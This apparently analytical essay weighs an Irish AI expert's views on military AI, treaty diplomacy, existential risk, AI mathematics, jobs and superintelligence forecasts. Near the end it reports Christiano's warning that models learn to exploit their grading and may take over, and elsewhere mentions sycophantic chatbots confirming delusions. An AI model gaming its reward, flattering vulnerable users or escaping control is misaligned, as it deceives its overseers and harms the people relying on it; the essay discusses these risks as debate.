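O'Sullivan told the committee that he had spent ten years trying to hold back military AI. In VideoParliament's *Paul Murphy* (2026), Murphy, another member of the Dáil, asked him about Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza to mark some 38,000 people as suspected Hamas operatives, after a check had found the system about 90% accurate. O'Sullivan answered that this was not responsible use. He argued that AI should never make decisions about people's lives, and that 90% or 99% accuracy is inadequate when lives are at risk. On Murphy's figures, about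 3,800 people would be wrongly marked at 90% accuracy, and 380 at 99%. The Israeli military has denied that it uses AI to identify militants.

Error rates alone can't justify the principle that a machine must never decide, because soldiers make mistakes too, and a machine might one day make fewer. The principle also depends on responsibility, since a program can't stand trial for a killing as a commander can. O'Sullivan's answer included this point when he said that such decisions have to be taken with great responsibility.

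Having a person sign off on each target isn't enough, either. Murphy called the system fully automated, but the magazine he cited, +972, had reported in 2024 that officers approved its targets, often after about 20 seconds. That makes it nominally semi-autonomous. The Irish Examiner quotes O'Sullivan's written statement that countries have reached "less agreement" on semi-autonomous use than on full autonomy. A ban on fully autonomous weapons might not cover the practice Murphy described.

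### Two routes to a treaty

O'Sullivan ultimately wants a treaty, but doubts that the UN will produce one, because China, Russia, the United States and Israel have not cooperated well with its processes. He puts more hope in Track II diplomacy, in which experts talk unofficially about matters that governments cannot yet discuss officially. In Track I, ministers talk to each other. Track II participants have often served in a government or an army but don't speak for it, so they can explore a compromise without committing anyone. His profile at HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, mentions several such efforts on AI and defence.

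In his experience these talks reveal more agreement than governments show in public. In his opening statement he claimed broad international support for banning fully autonomous nuclear weapons, fully autonomous weapons that target people, and unpredictable systems, such as those that keep learning while in use. Murphy asked which states were against this. O'Sullivan replied that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons seldom agrees on much, but that he had yet to meet a military person who didn't want such weapons banned. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since people who speak privately to an opponent of military AI can agree with him without consequences for their governments.

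*Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), gives a better idea of what experts can agree on in writing. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission in 2023. Murphy introduced O'Sullivan as a member, but the report lists him as one of 31 expert advisers and makes the chair and the 17 commissioners solely responsible for its content. The report's main idea is that militaries should build legal and ethical safeguards into a system from the first design to its retirement, so that people remain responsible for every critical decision.

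None of its five core recommendations would ban weapons that target people. The firmest is a legally binding agreement that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the explanation below it also allows national policy declarations, which a later government could change. The other four cover applying existing law and ethics, national policies on testing and training, a permanent international dialogue, and a network of experts. Even so, O'Sullivan told the committee that the United States had not signed up to the proposals.

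A week after him, the committee heard from Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer. Her statement, Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), called formal treaty talks "urgent and essential". She wanted a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that inherently operate without meaningful human control. For all other autonomous weapons, she wanted it to ensure that users understand them, can predict what they will do, and limit where and for how long they operate. More than 70 countries, including Ireland, have said it is time to start negotiating.

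Docherty and O'Sullivan want to ban much the same weapons, but she would start official talks with the countries that are ready, while he would first look for common ground with those that aren't. He warned that countries have to agree on limits before military AI becomes so common that limits are impractical. That is a good argument for her approach, because Track II talks have no deadline. But a treaty without the strongest military powers would not bind the countries most able to build these weapons.

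Ireland has helped to make such a treaty before. In May 2008 more than 100 countries met in Dublin and adopted a ban on cluster bombs without the United States, Russia or China. Higgins raised that precedent at the hearing and said she was preparing a bill of her own. O'Sullivan liked the idea of an Irish law on autonomous weapons and wanted it written as a model for other countries. But he told her that anyone with a laptop and an internet connection can start building an AI weapon. Inspectors would have a much harder time finding that work than finding a factory that makes cluster bombs.

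## Why does he reject existential-risk claims and AI hype?

In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. O'Sullivan takes the dangers of autonomous weapons seriously, but he rejected this warning, telling Silicon Republic that the existential-threat narrative was "at best, irresponsible". He has given several reasons over the years, some of which have held up much better than others.

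### Does it distract people from present harms?

In 2023, O'Sullivan complained that talk of extinction distracts from AI that amplifies human bias and from the work of making automated decisions fair, transparent and accountable. He repeated the complaint to the Irish parliament in April 2026, adding mental health and social media to his list of concerns.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The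 catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were also much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of O'Sullivan's claim. But a parliamentary committee has limited time, even if a person can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. O'Sullivan's own expert group is a small example in his favour. Its members argued about AGI to the end and ran out of time for their tailored checklists, though the argument may not have caused this. The EU AI Act is an example against him, since it covers both biased hiring software and loss of control.

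Extinction talk might also distract people indirectly, by increasing hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of that argument. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made people more afraid. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

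O'Sullivan seems to be right about which warnings move people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. But if warnings about extinction engage the public so poorly, they can hardly be distracting people much from other issues.

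### Would a believer switch it off?

In September 2023 O'Sullivan told Fox that it was "totally nuts" to call AI a threat to human existence. If its developers believed this, he argued, they would try to turn the technology off. He made the same point about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the Irish Examiner's *How safe is my job in the AI age?* (December 2025). Altman had warned the US Congress about existential threats, and O'Sullivan asked why he hadn't then gone home and "plugged out ChatGPT".

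The usual reply is competitive pressure. Suppose the head of a fairly careful AI company believes that the technology has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, but that the chance would rise to 15% if the company left the field to its rivals. Given that belief, switching off its chatbot would make things worse. A sincere person could reason like this, and so could someone who just wanted to get rich. O'Sullivan is therefore entitled to be suspicious, but continuing to build AI doesn't prove that the fear is fake.

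In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A delay that sets a company back is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, but this one is short, and smaller-scale research continues. Some Irish academics would probably be unmoved. In June, *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’* (Brennan, 2026) reported their doubts that advanced AI could escape human control.

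The argument also doesn't apply to people who have no chatbot to switch off. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and now warns that AI could wipe people out. O'Sullivan's explanation is that people like Hinton don't want to be on the wrong side of history, and in December 2025 he compared them to a dying atheist who decides to hedge. That may be true of some of them, but people hedge only against things they think could happen, and their warnings could be correct whatever their motives.

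### Climate change first

O'Sullivan told Silicon Republic that the real risks to humanity lie in the issues the UN's Sustainable Development Goals cover, especially climate change, poverty and the protection of human rights. He called statements about AI's existential threat "tone-deaf" by comparison. In *AI 2023*, an article he wrote for RTÉ that November, he pointed to flooding and damage to food production as harms that people can already see. He also described AI as a tool against climate change that researchers have used for almost two decades, including to manage fisheries and natural resources.

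Even if he has ranked the risks correctly, the lower one isn't necessarily negligible. Suppose one danger is certain to kill ten million people, while another has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion and otherwise kills nobody. The second is much less likely to do any harm, but its expected toll is 80 million. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probability for AI, but the worse the possible outcome, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, applies the same principle to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

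O'Sullivan doesn't apply his ranking consistently, either. He rightly doesn't conclude that people should talk less about biased hiring software, even though it also does less damage than climate change. To set extinction aside, he needs to show that its probability is close to zero, and his argument for that relies on what he thinks AI can't do.

### "They can't really do mathematics"

In October 2023 O'Sullivan told Walsh that large language models "can't reason, they can't really do mathematics", and don't really understand the world. He also told Fox that AI had already been trained on all the available information, so there was not much left for it to learn. In University College Cork's *AI optimism has turned into an over-hyping of the technology* (2025), he said generative AI systems are at their core "text prediction systems" that have no understanding or common sense and tend to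 make things up.

His remark about mathematics is no longer true, though it was a reasonable description of the chatbots of 2023, which often got long sums wrong. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes that four-dimensional spaces can take. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

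Knowing that a system predicts text tells us little about what it can't do. To predict what follows "4,817 × 3,906 =", a model has to produce 18,815,202. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, too many for people to have written out every product, so a model that reliably gets them right has to calculate. A model can also keep learning after it runs out of human text. It can attempt a problem many times, and developers can reward the attempts that a checker accepts. Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can often check the answer.

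O'Sullivan's claim about reliability is better supported. On 3 November 2025, he said in the Irish Examiner article *Climate change a bigger threat to humanity than 'science fiction' predictions* that it was "foolhardy" to think AI was anywhere near always completing even basic, mundane tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

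The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it probably exaggerates how often AI fails at ordinary work. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is less of a problem for someone who only needs help with text. But even an assistant that gets 97% of tasks right will make at least one mistake on about one day in four if it does ten tasks a day and its mistakes are independent.

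The same technology can settle a famous conjecture and still misread a picture that a child would understand. A proof checker can reject bad attempts at a proof, much as anyone can check a constraint solver's roster against the rules, but a worried person asking a chatbot for advice has no such checker.

His claim about understanding is harder to test, because he has never defined the word precisely. O'Sullivan's newspaper article *ChatGPT is not your friend* compares the chatbot to Dan Clancy, a pub regular in the Irish television comedy *Killinaskully* who earnestly answers any question and makes up a few details along the way. The article also repeats a well-known description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together according to how often they occur together. A system that did only this would make little progress on an unsolved problem in topology. The new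 proofs are therefore strong evidence of understanding, at least within mathematics, if the word means being able to use ideas in new situations, but they aren't evidence either way if it means having experiences or caring about the truth.

An AI system doesn't need that second kind of understanding to be dangerous. Chess programs beat every human player without caring who wins.

The article's best argument, which doesn't depend on any of this, concerns people with paranoid delusions. O'Sullivan worries that a sycophantic chatbot will confirm their beliefs, and he thinks that talk of nearly superhuman AI can give the chatbot a "god-like status" in their minds. Hype can do this harm whether or not it is true, and more capable chatbots could make the harm worse.

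### Jobs and the bubble

O'Sullivan is just as sceptical of forecasts of mass unemployment. He told Fox that AI will take over tasks within jobs but won't eliminate the jobs, and that stagecoach drivers learned to drive the buses and trains that replaced their coaches. In *'Relax': People's worst fears about AI are 'not going to happen'* (Wilson, 2023), he went further and claimed that no technology had ever eliminated more jobs than it created. When companies announced AI-related layoffs in 2025, he asked for the evidence and suggested that firms with something to sell were spreading the scare because it brings in business and investment.

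He was right to ask, because a company that has hired too many people would rather credit AI than admit a mistake. But there is now some evidence from Ireland. RTÉ reported in March 2026 that employment among 15-to-29-year-olds in sectors with a high AI risk, such as technology and finance, fell by 20% between 2023 and 2025. Meath Chronicle's *Many Irish workers fear their job is under threat from AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute that 7% of current jobs could go in the short to medium term. The 20% figure is a comparison over time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, and technology companies were also cutting staff for other reasons. This is not mass unemployment, but it is a bad sign for people looking for a first job.

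The stagecoach example also has a weakness. The drivers found new work because the new machines still needed drivers, but the machines replaced the horses. Past technologies left people plenty of tasks that machines couldn't do, whereas AGI, by definition, could do every intellectual task. O'Sullivan's confidence about office jobs in the long run therefore depends on his belief that AGI is far away. He is less optimistic about who gains in the meantime, and told Fox that higher productivity usually benefits owners rather than workers and that the resulting discontent had helped politicians such as Donald Trump.

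In December 2025 he also said there was "absolutely a bubble" in AI companies, because they had wrongly promised that generative AI was the path to AGI. He described "investments in the trillions but returns in the millions". If he meant revenue, he exaggerated the gap, since OpenAI alone was taking in billions a year, though it was also losing billions. He may still be right that investors have paid too much, but a crash would not settle what AI can do. Investors can lose money on a technology that works, as many did on Victorian railways.

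### Twenty years, or a hundred

O'Sullivan made his boldest forecast in the *Irish Examiner* interview of 3 November 2025, a date confirmed by University College Cork's *Media coverage*. He said AI was not showing progress towards superintelligence, "certainly not in 20 years, maybe not even 100". He called Hinton's outlook "gloomy and doomy" and some of his remarks "far too strong". Hinton thinks superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years, and he has not softened his position since the interview. Burne (2026) reported Hinton's latest warning in mid-November 2026, in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*.

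That same month Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia (November 2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for a different milestone, when AI would outdo top professionals in desk jobs, based on forecasts from experts and people with strong forecasting records.

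| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| O'Sullivan, November 2025 | Superintelligence | Not before 2045, perhaps not before 2125 |
| Hinton, cited in the same interview | Superintelligence | Possibly within five years |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" by late 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, polled April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming it happens this century |

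Only O'Sullivan and Hinton are forecasting the same thing. A takeover might not require AI that beats the best people at nearly everything, since a system could be very good at hacking or persuasion but weak at many other jobs. Christiano also spoke of a high risk of takeover rather than predicting that one will happen.

The institute's medians give O'Sullivan some support, because they fall after 2045 and superintelligence is harder to achieve than outperforming a good accountant. But they don't justify "certainly". A forecaster whose median is 2047 gives AI a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by then, and presumably not much less by 2045. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of October 2026, which might have changed some dates.

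O'Sullivan often reminds audiences that Hinton gets forecasts wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but Ireland's health service now employs more radiologists than ever. This is a good reason to distrust Hinton's dates, but a weaker reason to trust O'Sullivan's forecast of 100 years, especially since he cites Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. His claim that AI shows no progress towards superintelligence has also become hard to defend, because superintelligence means being superhuman in nearly every field, and AI has made progress in at least one of them, mathematics.

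He has sometimes been more moderate than his best-known quotes suggest. In his RTÉ article he wrote that "we need to address both short-term and long-term risks", and he counted an existential threat from very advanced AI among the long-term ones. In the November 2025 interview he denied "poo-pooing" Hinton and said that talk of doomsday was "in a sense" a good thing, because it makes people focus on preventing it. This is hard to reconcile with "totally nuts". Perhaps he objects mainly to the tone and quantity of the warnings, and would be happy for a few researchers to work on the problem quietly.

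O'Sullivan does not seem to have commented publicly on the mathematical results of autumn 2026 or on Christiano's warning. In a written statement to the Irish parliament in April 2026, quoted by the Irish Examiner, he still saw "major obstacles" to building systems that can really compete with people.
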